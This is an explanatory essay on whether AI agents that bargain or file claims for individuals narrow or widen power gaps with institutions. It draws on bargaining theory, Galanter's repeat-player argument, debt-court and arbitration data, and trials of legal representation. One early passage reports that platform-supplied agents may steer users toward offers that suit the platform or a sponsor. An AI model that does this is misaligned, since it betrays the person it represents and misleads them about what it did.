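# Do personal AI negotiators narrow or widen power gaps between individuals and institutions?

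## What is a personal AI negotiator, and what would narrow or widen a power gap?

A personal AI negotiator is an AI agent that bargains, raises disputes or files claims for one person. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It reads web pages and messages, works out what to do next, fills in forms, writes letters and sometimes makes phone calls. Economists and lawyers call the person an agent acts for its principal. The other side, or counterparty, may be a stranger selling a used bicycle, but more often it is an institution, meaning a company, landlord, creditor, insurer or public body that deals with many individuals under its own procedures.

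A personal AI negotiator can haggle over a price, ask an internet provider to reverse an increase in a monthly bill, pursue an insurance claim, appeal a refused benefit, or answer a job offer with a request for more pay. Not all of these are bargaining. An official who hears a benefit appeal is supposed to decide whether the claimant has a right to the money, not negotiate a compromise. But in every case a person may get more by pressing, which takes time and knowledge that the other side usually has more of.

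By late 2026, agents of this kind were on the mass market. Meta launched one called Muse in September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists selling a car for more and lowering a bill among the uses. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports Meta's figure that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set one up within six weeks. OpenAI sells a similar assistant, called a dot, which it opened to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that catches an increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

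It is not always obvious whom an agent works for. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) counts firms as well as consumers as principals, because firms deploy agents too. It also distinguishes between agents that users take from site to site and "bowling-shoe" agents, which platforms lend to visitors the way bowling alleys lend shoes. A borrowed agent is convenient and knows the platform's systems, but it may steer the user toward whatever suits the platform. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* (LaMontagne) describes a shopper who buys insurance through a helpful agent and likes the price, but cannot tell whether the agent passed over a better offer or favoured a sponsored one. An agent like this counts as a personal negotiator only to the extent that it is loyal, meaning that it puts its principal's interests ahead of its maker's or the counterparty's,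 within the limits of the law and honest dealing.

### Two gaps under one name

"The power gap" can mean the gap between an individual and an institution, which is about how much of what is at stake goes to the customer, tenant or claimant and how much the company or office keeps. It can also mean the gap between individuals who face the same institution. A tool can narrow one of these gaps while widening the other. For example, Meta gave Muse the ability to phone businesses in November 2026, but only for paying subscribers (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). A subscriber whose agent talks a company into a lower bill is then better off relative to both the company and a neighbour with the free version.

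Much of the disagreement about personal AI negotiators comes from treating these gaps as one. Evidence that users save money is relevant to the gap between users and institutions, but it doesn't show who the users are or what happens to everyone else.

### What a party gets from a deal

Economists break a bargain into a few parts. A party's outside option is what it gets if the two sides fail to agree. Its reservation price is the worst price it would still accept, so a ceiling for a buyer and a floor for a seller. The surplus is the joint gain from agreeing, over and above both parties' outside options, and a party's bargaining share is the fraction of the surplus that it obtains. Put together:

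*a party's gain = its outside option + its share × surplus*

This is a version of the bargaining solution that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. The two parties' shares add up to one.

In everyday use, "bargaining power" often refers to both the share and the outside option in the formula. *Bargaining position, bargaining power, and the property rights approach* (Schmitz, 2013) calls the share "power" and the outside option "position." The distinction matters because an agent might improve a person's position without making that person any better at haggling.

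A better alternative can get someone a better deal even if they negotiate no better than before. In an example from CORE Econ's free textbook material, *Changing the rules*, a polluting firm called Bunker makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a worker whose quality of life elsewhere would be 50. Bunker offers 51, just enough to keep the worker, and gets 169 itself. When life elsewhere improves to 80, Bunker has to offer 81 and gets only 139. The worker still gets just one unit more than they would by leaving, so the whole gain of 30 comes from the better alternative. The textbook lists a powerful job search engine on the worker's phone among the things that could bring about such a change, and that is close to a description of an AI agent.

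Each side's share depends heavily on who has the right to make the offer. CORE Econ's *Property and power* describes experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and another can only accept or refuse. The proposer usually ends up with more than half, and does better still when two people compete to accept. Job seekers are often in the same position as those competing responders, as is anyone who signs a standard contract. Patience also matters. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two parties take turns making offers, equally patient ones split the surplus evenly, while a party that can wait much longer than the other takes nearly all of it.

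### A worked price

In an invented example, a customer values a year of some service at 100, and supplying it costs the firm 40. A rival charges 70 for the same service, but the customer considers the trouble of switching as bad as losing 15. That trouble includes the forms, the phone queue and perhaps a day without a connection. If the customer leaves, the firm gets nothing, so its outside option is 0.

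The customer would get 100 − 70 − 15 = 15 by leaving. If the customer stays, the two sides create 100 − 40 = 60 between them, so the surplus is 60 − 15 − 0 = 45. The firm's reservation price is 40, and the customer's is 85, because at any higher price the customer would do better by switching.

Without negotiating, the customer pays 85. The firm has no reason to ask for less and would lose the sale if it asked for more. A customer who haggles and obtains a share of 0.2 gains 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 24, so the price is 76. With a share of 0.4, the gain is 33 and the price is 67. If the share is 0.2 but an agent takes over all the trouble of switching, the outside option rises to 30 and the surplus shrinks to 30. The customer then gains 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 36, and the price is 64. If the firm responds by bargaining harder and cuts the customer's share to 0.1, the price rises to 67.

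| Situation | Customer's outside option | Surplus | Customer's share | Customer's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 15 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| Some skill | 15 | 45 | 0.2 | 24 | 76 |
| More skill | 15 | 45 | 0.4 | 33 | 67 |
| Some skill, no switching trouble | 30 | 30 | 0.2 | 36 | 64 |
| The same, after the firm hardens | 30 | 30 | 0.1 | 33 | 67 |

Doubling the customer's share saves 9, while removing the switching trouble saves 12 with no added skill. In general, each unit added to a person's outside option gains them one minus their share of the surplus, because the improvement also reduces the surplus that the two sides divide. A better outside option therefore helps weak bargainers most. A customer with a share of zero would get the full 15, just as Bunker's worker got the full 30. Skill is worth less as outside options improve. Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.4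 gains the customer 9 when the surplus is 45 but only 6 when it is 30.

There is also a limit to what the firm can win back by hard bargaining. So long as switching stays easy, even a customer with no share of the surplus pays 70, which beats the 76 of the customer who haggled with some skill and had no help with switching. To recover more than that, the firm has to go after the outside option itself. (With less trouble in switching to begin with, or a rival who charged more, skill would count for relatively more. The figures are only there to fix ideas.)

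Agents can narrow the gap between customers and the firm while widening the gap among customers. Using the same numbers, suppose half the customers have an agent that gets them a share of 0.4 and the other half never negotiate. Customers with agents pay 67 and the rest pay 85. The firm's average margin falls from 45 to 36, so customers as a group have gained relative to the firm, but customers who used to pay the same price now pay prices 18 apart. In this example the firm cannot recover its losses by charging customers without agents more, since they would leave at any price above 85. It would have more room to raise prices on real customers who never look at a rival's price.

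### Four channels

An agent can change the outcome by getting a person to take part at all, by adding skill, or by improving the outside option, and the institution may respond to any of these. The formula has no term for taking part because it assumes that two parties are already bargaining. Suppose a customer would save 9 by haggling at a share of 0.2, but values the time and irritation of the phone call at 12. A sensible customer would then pay 85 without calling. If an agent reduces that burden to 1, the same haggling leaves the customer 8 better off, though nobody has become more skilful. In claims and appeals, getting people to take part may well matter more than the other channels combined, because a person who never files gets nothing however good the case is. Whether it also narrows the gap between individuals depends on who was staying away before, and on whether those people are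 the ones who use agents.

Negotiating skill affects how the customer and the firm split the value of a deal, so the firm loses whatever share the customer gains. If both sides get better agents of equal strength, the split may not change. If the firm's agent improves faster, the customer can end up worse off than before anyone had an agent. Relative skill also matters between individuals, but one person may get more out of an identical agent than another does. Machine fluency here means the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what one wants.

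An agent can improve a person's outside option, meaning what they could get elsewhere, even if the firm has better negotiating software. For example, it can find a rival with a better offer and handle the paperwork. In a dispute, the outside option is what the person could expect from a court or an ombudsman, less the trouble of going there, and an agent can improve it by drafting the filing. Some institutions have no rival, however. Nobody can take a benefit claim to a different benefits office, so the only outside option is to appeal.

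The institution's response can undo gains made in any of these ways. The firm in the example bargained harder, but it could have cost the customer more by making switching more inconvenient or refusing to deal with agents. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). An exercise in the textbook with the Bunker example is to work out how the firm could make the worker's outside option worse, and one suggested answer is to agree with a firm in the next town to hold pay down. But a company that expects every customer to ask for the lower price may find it cheaper to offer that price to everyone.

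### Why some economists expect a levelling

The hopeful view starts from transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs shape how firms and markets are organised. Shahidi and colleagues observe that the costs often come from human labour, much of which AI agents could do at very low marginal cost. Agents would then replace some of the brokers and negotiators that people now hire. More important for individuals, agents would make it worthwhile to attempt things that people now don't bother with, because each attempt would cost almost nothing and the agent could keep trying after a failure.

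That part of the argument, which rests on participation and outside options, is the strongest. The economists go further in a table of markets where agents could help. A family buys a home perhaps once in a decade and faces professionals who do it daily. The economists write that an agent drawing on the experience of millions of transactions would give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". No measurements support this prediction, and it covers only what a frequent transactor knows. Sellers also treat frequent buyers well because they may come back, and software can't give a one-time buyer future business to withhold.

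Their point about patience needs a similar qualification. People tire of haggling, but an agent uses computing rather than human time, and computing keeps getting cheaper, so an agent can open talks earlier and hold out longer. The economists imagine one that starts work in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027. Rubinstein's result implies that greater patience should bring a larger share. But patience in that result also depends on how much a party loses by waiting for the thing itself, and an agent doesn't change that. A tenant may still need a flat by Friday, and a claimant who cannot pay the rent until the insurer pays cannot hold out. Starting early helps people who can plan ahead, and they are often the ones with money.

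Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether AI agents will reduce firms' excess profits. They recall that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, which it largely failed to do. Sellers found new ways to make prices hard to compare, and where products differed, better matching between buyers and goods could even raise prices. They see the strongest case for lower profits where those profits depend on customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that does not fit how they use the phone. But they warn that an agent that reveals the preferences of the person it represents may help a firm set a personal price. They also warn that a market can become congested when taking part requires little effort, as has already happened to employers receiving customised job applications. Their central claim is that lower transaction costs let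 more worthwhile deals happen, which increases the total gains but does not by itself determine how they are divided.

### Why others expect "agentic inequality"

In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Matthew Sharp, Omer Bilgin, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond use the title phrase to mean disparities in power, opportunity and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents and differences in what those agents can do. People and organisations can differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, and access to tools and data. It also includes disposition, since an aggressive manner may help an agent in a negotiation but hurt it in customer service. Numbers matter because a well-funded organisation can run many agents on a problem in parallel, while current pricing may make that unaffordable for an individual.

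Earlier worries about a digital divide concerned tools, and a person with a worse computer mostly just worked more slowly. Sharp and colleagues argue that agents are different because they act as delegates. Someone with many good agents can hand over whole tasks at a scale no individual could manage, and one party's agent can compete directly with another's and beat it. In consumer markets, they see a main risk that corporate agents will outmatch those of consumers, and they state that a sophisticated corporate agent can consistently exploit a weaker consumer agent. In October 2025, their evidence for this was a simulation study and a magazine article. They also expect wealthier people to use premium agents to get better results from health care, courts and public offices, and they add that a public service that adapts to agents could leave people without one worse off than they are today.

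Even so, they think consumer agents open to everyone could check the power of firms by comparing shops, negotiating prices and spotting deception, and that publicly provided agents could fill in forms and pursue entitlements for people who currently can't get through the paperwork. They also ask what baseline agents should be compared with, since societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. If a premium agent costs a few hundred dollars a year and replaces a lawyer who cost thousands, the gap between rich and poor may shrink even though the rich have the better agent. But if it replaces a phone call that people of all incomes used to make themselves, it creates a new gap.

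Both papers predict a free or cheap basic agent alongside a better one for those who pay, and in both, much depends on whether returns to quality diminish, so that beyond some point a better agent is of little further use. The answer probably differs from channel to channel. For finding the rival at 70, or for filing a claim before the deadline, a free agent that gets it right is worth as much as an expensive one. In a contest over the share, an agent's value depends on how it compares with the other side's, so no fixed level of quality is good enough, and an institution that handles thousands of such contests can spread the cost of a superior agent over all of them.

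## Why do institutions usually come out ahead of individuals?

In 1974 the law professor Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, tried to explain why courts that apply the same rules to everyone still tend to favour large organisations. He argued that the advantage comes from repetition. A repeat player, such as an insurer, finance company or tax office, goes through the same kind of dispute many times, has little at stake in any one of them, and can plan for the long run. A one-shotter, such as an accident victim, goes through it once or rarely, usually with a claim so large that losing it would be a disaster or so small that pursuing it costs more than it would bring in.

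Most repeat players are larger and richer than their opponents, so the advantages tend to accumulate on one side. But some repeat players are poor. Galanter's example is the destitute alcoholic, who is in court constantly and gains almost nothing from the experience. A wealthy defendant, meanwhile, may appear only once. Galanter offered all this as conjecture, based on other researchers' observations, many of them from the 1960s. Later researchers have tested parts of it.

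### How repetition pays

Institutions have an advantage before any dispute begins. A landlord with many flats writes the lease and requires a deposit. If the tenant later disputes a charge for a stained carpet, the landlord already has the money, so the tenant has to bring the claim. Galanter observed that slow, crowded courts protect whoever holds the money or goods, and that repeat players can usually arrange to be that party.

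Repeat players also keep records with the next dispute in mind. Galanter drew on a study of American car manufacturers and the dealers whose franchises they cancelled. A dealer's lawyer usually had no experience arguing the relevant statute, the Good Faith Act. The manufacturer's lawyers had argued it before, improved the same brief from case to case, and could change how the company kept its files to be ready for any suit.

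Court officials can also make things easier for creditors and landlords. In one small claims court, the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the heavy users, all creditors, appeared each day. This evened out the clerk's work and saved the creditors trips to court. The only other favouritism an observer saw was that the clerk was readier to believe the creditor's version, because he knew the creditor but not the debtor. In a Detroit housing court, clerks helped landlords fill in their forms, and the court waited about 45 minutes for a late landlord before dismissing the case. It gave late tenants no such extra time until the researchers asked why.

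A party with many cases can also tolerate losing some of them, because the results average out. Suppose, with invented figures, that an injured driver has a 60 percent chance of winning $100,000 in court and otherwise gets nothing. An insurer that took a thousand such claims to trial would pay about $60,000 per claim on average, so it can treat a trial and a $60,000 settlement as roughly equal. The driver has only one claim and may accept $40,000 to avoid the risk of getting nothing. That lower reservation price would save the insurer $20,000. Galanter cites studies of car accidents in which insurers underpaid large claims, and suggests that claimants accepted less to avoid delay and risk. Insurers overpaid small claims, apparently because fighting them cost too much, so a cheap way to keep pursuing a small claim could help individuals.

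The same indifference to any single result lets a repeat player choose its precedents. The car manufacturers wanted court rulings that would guide their dealings with dealers for years. So they settled cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fought those where the facts favoured the manufacturer, even if that meant spending $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. Individual dealers mostly wanted money, so they accepted the settlements. Judges could be fair and still produce a body of law that favoured the manufacturers, because they saw only the cases the manufacturers had chosen to fight.

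Repeat players can also lobby for rules. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes new laws in Virginia and Washington that require companies suing over a debt to file documents showing that they have the right person and the right amount. A company with thousands of suits pending has good reason to follow such a bill and send someone to argue about it, while a person sued once over a credit card has almost none. Galanter warned that even when rules favour one-shotters, they often go unenforced. California, Connecticut and Minnesota already had similar requirements, and research there suggests that courts may not examine the documents thoroughly.

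Organisations also get their way outside the courts. *A Classic at 25*, a retrospective on Galanter's essay, argues that doing well in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. An AI agent that made every dispute fair would therefore leave much of their advantage in place.

### Debt courts, where most people never answer

Galanter remarked that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up. US debt collection comes close to this. A bank, a hospital or a debt buyer sues an individual, often for less than $5,000. Debt buyers are firms that buy unpaid debts, sometimes for less than a cent on the dollar, and try to collect the full amount. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) drew on about 70 studies and on court statistics from every state. Where data existed, more than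 70 percent of debt suits over the previous decade had ended in default, meaning the defendant lost by not responding or appearing. Fewer than 10 percent of defendants had a lawyer, while nearly all plaintiffs did. The number of suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and their share of civil cases rose from one in nine to one in four.

Newer figures look no better. Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) puts the share of defaults at up to 82 percent, and by 2026 Pew put the share of defendants with a lawyer at under 4 percent. In *One-Sided Litigation* (2023), Johnson Raba examined 2.2 million California court records from 2009 to 2020 and found that creditors obtained a judgment in 57 percent of cases. Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) counts 2 million suits for 2022 but says the true number may be as high as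 4.7 million, because courts don't always identify debt cases in their data.

A court enters a default judgment without testing the claim. Every state sets a time limit for suing over a debt, from three years in Mississippi to ten in Rhode Island, but the court generally considers the limit only if the defendant raises it. If nobody answers the suit, a creditor can win on an expired debt. An interviewee in GBH's *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026) said decision-makers mostly "rubber stamp" what the plaintiff asks for when the defendant is absent. Massachusetts then allows 12 percent interest a year, which adds $360 to a $3,000 judgment in the first year.

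A few companies bring a large part of these suits. In the four states with data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23 percent of all debt cases in 2025, nearly five times as many as it filed in 2019. Nine debt buyers accounted for 43 percent of the civil and small claims caseload in Massachusetts in 2015. Legal scholars call such companies assembly-line plaintiffs. The National Center for State Courts' *Meeting the Challenges of High-Volume Civil Dockets* describes their lawyers' business model as handling huge numbers of cases with little effort on each, helped by insider knowledge of the courts. Plaintiffs in these courts therefore had routine processing before defendants did. A company that already has the templates, the account data and a lawyer in the building can file one more suit at very little cost.

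However, the problem predates automation, which increases the number of cases by making them cheaper to process. *Decreasing Supply to the Assembly Line of Debt Collection Litigation* (2022) points out that mass defaults and defendants without lawyers go back to the beginning of the Republic.

We also can't tell from the default figures how many defendants would have won, and many presumably owe the money. In a study of more than 165,000 Utah cases that Pew summarises, 53 percent of defendants with lawyers won, against 19 percent of those without. But lawyers may choose winnable cases, and only trials that assign help at random can rule that out. Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* reports that having a lawyer was associated with a 91.1 percent lower likelihood of default across 190,085 cases, but this is almost true by definition,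 since a lawyer's first job is to respond.

### Arbitration and the choice of who decides

Many contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker issues a binding ruling in place of a court. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) covers all 3,945 cases filed and closed between 2003 and 2007 that the American Arbitration Association handled nationally under employer-written procedures. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of them after a hearing, and employees won 21.4 percent of those. Employees won less often, and won less money, against employers with several cases, and did worse still when the same arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer. According to *Arbitration Favors Repeat Player* (2016), which cites Colvin's numbers, employees in these repeat pairings won 12 percent of the time, with an average award of $7,451, compared with $27,039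 in other cases.

Colvin and Gough (2015) found both patterns again in 2,802 awards over 11 years. A later study, *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, confirmed only the first. Employees did worse against employers with very many cases, but a repeat pairing of employer and arbitrator made no difference. This is possibly because an employer with hundreds of cases is bound to meet some arbitrators more than once, so an apparent effect of repeat pairing may partly be an effect of the employer's size. The evidence that employees do worse against large, experienced employers is therefore stronger than the evidence that arbitrators favor employers who use them again.

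Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) examined the mechanism more directly in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, using 4,699 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers decided between 1998 and 2019. In each dispute, a computer draws a random list of arbitrators, typically ten, and sends it to both sides. Each side strikes the names it does not want and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case. If both sides were equally informed, each would strike the arbitrators who favour the other, leaving the more neutral ones.

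The economists estimated how generous each arbitrator was by comparing awards in similar cases at the same place and time. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the investor had asked for, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. In the 536 cases for which the economists had the full random lists of arbitrators, those with below-average awards were roughly 50 percent more likely to get the case than those with above-average awards. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. Compared with unrepresented investors, those who hired lawyers specialising in this kind of arbitration got arbitrators whose typical awards were about 8 percentage points higher.

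Arbitrators earn a fee only when the parties select them, so if firms know who is generous and investors don't, every arbitrator has a reason to lean toward the firms. Egan and colleagues built a model of this competition and fitted it to the data. In the model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60 percent of that increase comes from removing firms' advantage in using strikes, and the other 40 percent from removing the tilt of the whole pool, which investors can't avoid even by striking well. Doubling arbitrators' pay, which reformers had suggested to help consumers, would lower the average award by $45,000 because arbitrators would have more to gain from pleasing firms. These dollar figures depend on the model, whereas the 50 percent difference in selection comes directly from the lists.

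### The objection from selection

A low win rate at trial may be very weak evidence of who is favoured, because most disputes settle and the ones that don't are unusual. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) makes the classic version of this argument.

Suppose a claim is for $10,000 and a trial would cost each side $2,000. If both sides put the claimant's chances at 90 percent, the claimant will accept anything above $7,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $11,000, so they settle. If the claimant expects to win with a probability of 80 percent and the defendant thinks it is 30 percent, the claimant wants at least $6,000 and the defendant will pay at most $5,000, so they go to trial. In general, when *p* is the claimant's estimate of winning, *q* the defendant's, *J* the amount at stake and *c* each side's cost, there is room to settle only if

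*(p − q) × J ≤ 2c*

Clear cases, where both sides expect the same result, therefore tend to end before judgment. A side that also cares about precedent has an extra reason to settle the cases it would lose. For example, an employer facing 100 claims, half of them good, might pay 45 of the good ones in full and fight the rest. Employees would then win 5 of the 55 decided cases, or 9 percent, although the employer had already paid nearly everyone with a good claim.

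The core of this argument holds up. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* concludes that empirical work has largely confirmed that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes, but has not supported Priest and Klein's better-known prediction that claimants should win about half of trials. Siegelman and Donohue's *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation* (1995) uses the business cycle as a test and finds that discrimination cases filed in recessions settled more often after filing and won less often, which fits the idea that weaker cases settle. The size of the selection bias is less certain. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) finds that the average settlement in New York data was very close to the average judgment, so the bias may be small there, but it also shows that the usual models can be made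 to fit.

All this applies to Colvin's 21.4 percent, which on its own cannot show that employers have an unfair advantage. The gap between large and small employers is somewhat stronger evidence, because selection explains it only if large employers settle differently. They may well do so, and they may also have better personnel departments and so give employees fewer good claims. Colvin offers large employers' greater resources and expertise as an explanation, but the data don't separate it from the other two.

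The finding on arbitrators holds up much better. Egan and colleagues compared arbitrators on the same random list for the same dispute, so differences between disputes cannot explain why one was chosen over another. Settlement could still bias the result, because firms may settle more readily after drawing a generous arbitrator, who would then be missing from the decided cases. But firms' advantage fell by more than half after a 2007 rule change limited each side to four strikes per list, when strikes had previously been unlimited. We would expect that drop if strikes mattered, and settlement alone would not obviously produce it.

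The default figures also hold up, because they cover suits that creditors filed, including those that settled, rather than only those that went to trial. Creditors choose whom to sue, which limits what defaults can tell us about the merits, but the figures still show that most of the people sued never took part.

Much of the objection also fits Galanter's argument, since settling weak cases and fighting strong ones is one of the advantages he lists. Settlements aren't a neutral benchmark either, because a one-shotter who fears delay and total loss will accept less than the claim is worth.

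### Which advantages an agent could copy

A personal agent could take over much of the record-keeping without anyone else's help. It can photograph and date the state of a flat on moving day, save the emails, track the deadline and notice that a debt is too old to sue over. It should also have little financial reason to settle early. Galanter cites a finding that, for all but the largest injury claims, lawyers lose money by preparing thoroughly instead of settling early, but an agent's preparation costs very little. Gains are most likely in standardised work. *Pro Se Automation* finds that the recent rise in federal cases brought without a lawyer is concentrated where documents are formulaic and absent from more complex cases. Answering a debt suit is often formulaic too. If many more defendants answered, filing debt suits in bulk would no longer be cheap, since a few hours of a lawyer's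 time is a serious cost on a $3,000 claim.

Other advantages depend on having seen many cases. A single user's agent has seen only one, but the company that provides it may have seen millions. The company could learn which arbitrators are generous, which insurers improve a first offer when pressed, and what similar claims settled for, and so give each user something like a brokerage firm's private strike list. The results for specialist lawyers suggest that people can benefit from experience gained on other people's cases. In the arbitration model, if enough investors became informed, even people without agents would benefit, because arbitrators would no longer gain by favoring firms. If only some investors became informed, the gap among investors could grow. The economists find that giving both sides more strikes would help informed consumers and hurt uninformed ones.

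A provider could also build the reputation that a one-shotter lacks. An insurer that knows a provider's agents always appeal wrongful refusals has reason to refuse less often. It is harder for a provider to pass on the advantage of playing the odds, which is that wins in some cases make up for losses in others. Telling the injured driver that the chance of winning is 60 percent does not make losing bearable. The provider would have to share the loss to do that.

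Galanter asked the same question about specialist lawyers, who are repeat players working for one-shotters, and concluded that they close only part of the gap. They supply expertise and familiarity with the other side. But professional ethics forbid them to sacrifice one client's case to help the others, which insurers do with their own cases. They also depend on good relations with the courts and opponents they meet regularly, while each client soon leaves. An agent provider that deals with the same insurers every day would have a similar incentive to stay on good terms with them.

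An AI agent can't give a person the power to write the contract. Virtually all American brokerage contracts require arbitration, so an agent can point out the clause but will struggle to find a broker without one. Helping a person with one dispute also doesn't give them a say in how legislators draft the rules. The agent's provider could lobby, but it would do so for itself, and Galanter noted that even lawyers who press for reforms on their clients' behalf have an interest in keeping the law complicated enough to need lawyers. And someone who needs the money now can't wait out a long dispute, even with an agent.

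## How much does having a human advocate change the outcome?

Lawyers are the best-studied kind of human advocate. In the strongest studies, who gets offered a lawyer is random, so lawyers can't pick the cases they expect to win. Most of these trials took place in eviction courts. *Disrupting the Eviction System* (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4 percent of American tenants threatened with eviction have a lawyer, compared with 83 percent of landlords.

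*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial that began in Manhattan's housing court in 1993. A paralegal approached poor tenants who were queuing to answer a landlord's claim for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer checked that each one faced eviction and would benefit from representation, then opened a numbered envelope that determined whether the tenant was offered a volunteer lawyer or returned to the same place in the queue. There were 134 tenants in each group. The court entered judgment against 52 percent of the tenants without the offer and 32 percent of those with it. In the group without the offer, 28 percent failed to appear in court, compared with 16 percent in the other group. Tenants with the offer also received fewer eviction warrants, and more of them got an agreement that the landlord would make repairs or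 reduce the rent.

The volunteers came mostly from corporate law firms and typically handled one or two of these cases, with guidance from legal aid staff, so specialists might have done better. The judges had a reputation for helping tenants who came alone, which would also make the lawyers' effect look smaller. But the legal aid lawyer had chosen cases in which representation seemed likely to help, so an average tenant might gain less. The researchers had only court records, which don't show who moved out or which landlords made the repairs.

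### An offer of help and the use of it

Only 56 percent of the tenants in the offer group got a lawyer. Legal aid staff had first planned to give some tenants in that group only advice or a paralegal's help, and the help those tenants received was inconsistent. In the other group, 4 percent found lawyers on their own. The 20-point difference in judgments is therefore the effect of being offered a lawyer, and the effect of having one is presumably larger.

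Invented numbers show how to get from one effect to the other. Suppose 100 people are offered help and 60 of them win, while 40 win in a comparison group of 100. In the first group 50 people have a representative, and in the second 10 do. Because chance formed the groups, about 10 people in the first group would have found a representative anyway. Another 50 went without one despite the offer. The offer changed the situation of the remaining 40, so the 20 extra wins must have come from them, and 20/40 is 50 percentage points. In general:

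*effect of representation = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in representation*

This works only if the offer affects outcomes solely through representation and discourages nobody from finding a representative. The result also applies only to people who got a representative because of the offer. It doesn't measure how much representation would help those who turned the offer down.

For the Manhattan trial, the same division gives 20/0.52, or about 38 percentage points. The gap in the article's abstract is smaller, at 29 points, with judgments against 22 percent of tenants who had lawyers and 51 percent of those who did not. That comparison groups tenants by whether they actually had a lawyer instead of by the random assignment in the envelopes, so other differences between the groups could bias it.

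New York City later offered lawyers on a far larger scale. A law of August 2017 promised free representation in housing court to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line, and the city introduced it a few zip codes at a time. Cassidy and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, used the staggered start in place of a lottery and analysed 727,692 cases filed between 2016 and June 2019. Where the programme began, the share of tenants with a lawyer rose by 12.4 points, and the share of cases in which the landlord won possession fell by 4.0 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 32-point drop in the landlord's chance of winning possession when a tenant gained a lawyer. By the same method, the tenant's chance of being evicted by a city marshal fell by 8.4 points. These may be overestimates, because court records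 may have missed some of the tenants whom the programme represented. In the paper's worst case, the effects would be about half as large.

Simply comparing tenants with and without lawyers would have been misleading here. In that comparison, tenants with lawyers faced larger money judgments, probably because people in deeper trouble were more likely to get a lawyer. The citywide trend isn't a reliable guide to the programme's effect either. Evictions carried out by marshals fell from 28,849 in 2013 to 16,996 in 2019, and the city regards the programme as a success. Cassidy and Currie pass on a warning from Ingrid Gould Ellen and her co-authors, who also studied the early rollout, that evictions had been falling since 2011 in neighbourhoods with and without the programme.

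The 4-point figure is more relevant to a city deciding whether to fund such a programme, and the 32-point figure to a tenant deciding whether to accept a lawyer. The same distinction will matter for AI agents, because the effect of offering everyone in a city a free agent depends on how many people use it and who they are. A company's reported success rate among its own users doesn't measure the effect of either offering an agent or using one, because people who choose to use an agent may differ from those who don't.

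### Two trials in Massachusetts

Two later trials compared full representation with more limited help. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports on one that ran mainly in a specialised Housing Court, and compares its results with those of a companion trial in a general District Court. In both trials, legal aid lawyers ran clinics that helped people sued by their landlords prepare an answer and a formal request for evidence. Some of these people, chosen at random, were then also offered a lawyer for the whole case. In the Housing Court trial, filing the request for evidence automatically postponed the hearing by two weeks.

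The comparison groups in the two trials had different access to legal help. In the Housing Court trial, the legal aid office referred comparison group members to a "lawyer for the day," who could join them for hallway bargaining and mediation but did not argue before the judge or file motions. In the District Court trial, 96 percent of the comparison group had no legal help beyond the clinic.

| | Housing Court | District Court |
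|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 184 | 129 |
| Kept their home, offered full representation | 33% | 66% |
| Kept their home, comparison group | 34% | 38% |
| Months of rent saved, offered full representation | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Months of rent saved, comparison group | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Demanded a jury trial, offered full representation | 18% | 81% |
| Demanded a jury trial, comparison group | 9% | 74% |

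In the Housing Court trial, people offered full representation received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, against 1.7 hours for the others, and had nothing measurable to show for it. The trial was too small to rule out modest benefits, but the two groups' results were close on almost every measure. In the District Court trial, the offer raised the share who kept their homes by 28 points. (The savings in rent varied enormously from case to case, so that average is less informative.)

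The result may mean that the lawyer for the day was as good as a full-time one. Greiner and colleagues take this possibility seriously but are not fully convinced. Only 57 percent of the members of the comparison group whose cases reached court used the lawyer for the day, although the desk was hard to miss on the way to the courtroom.

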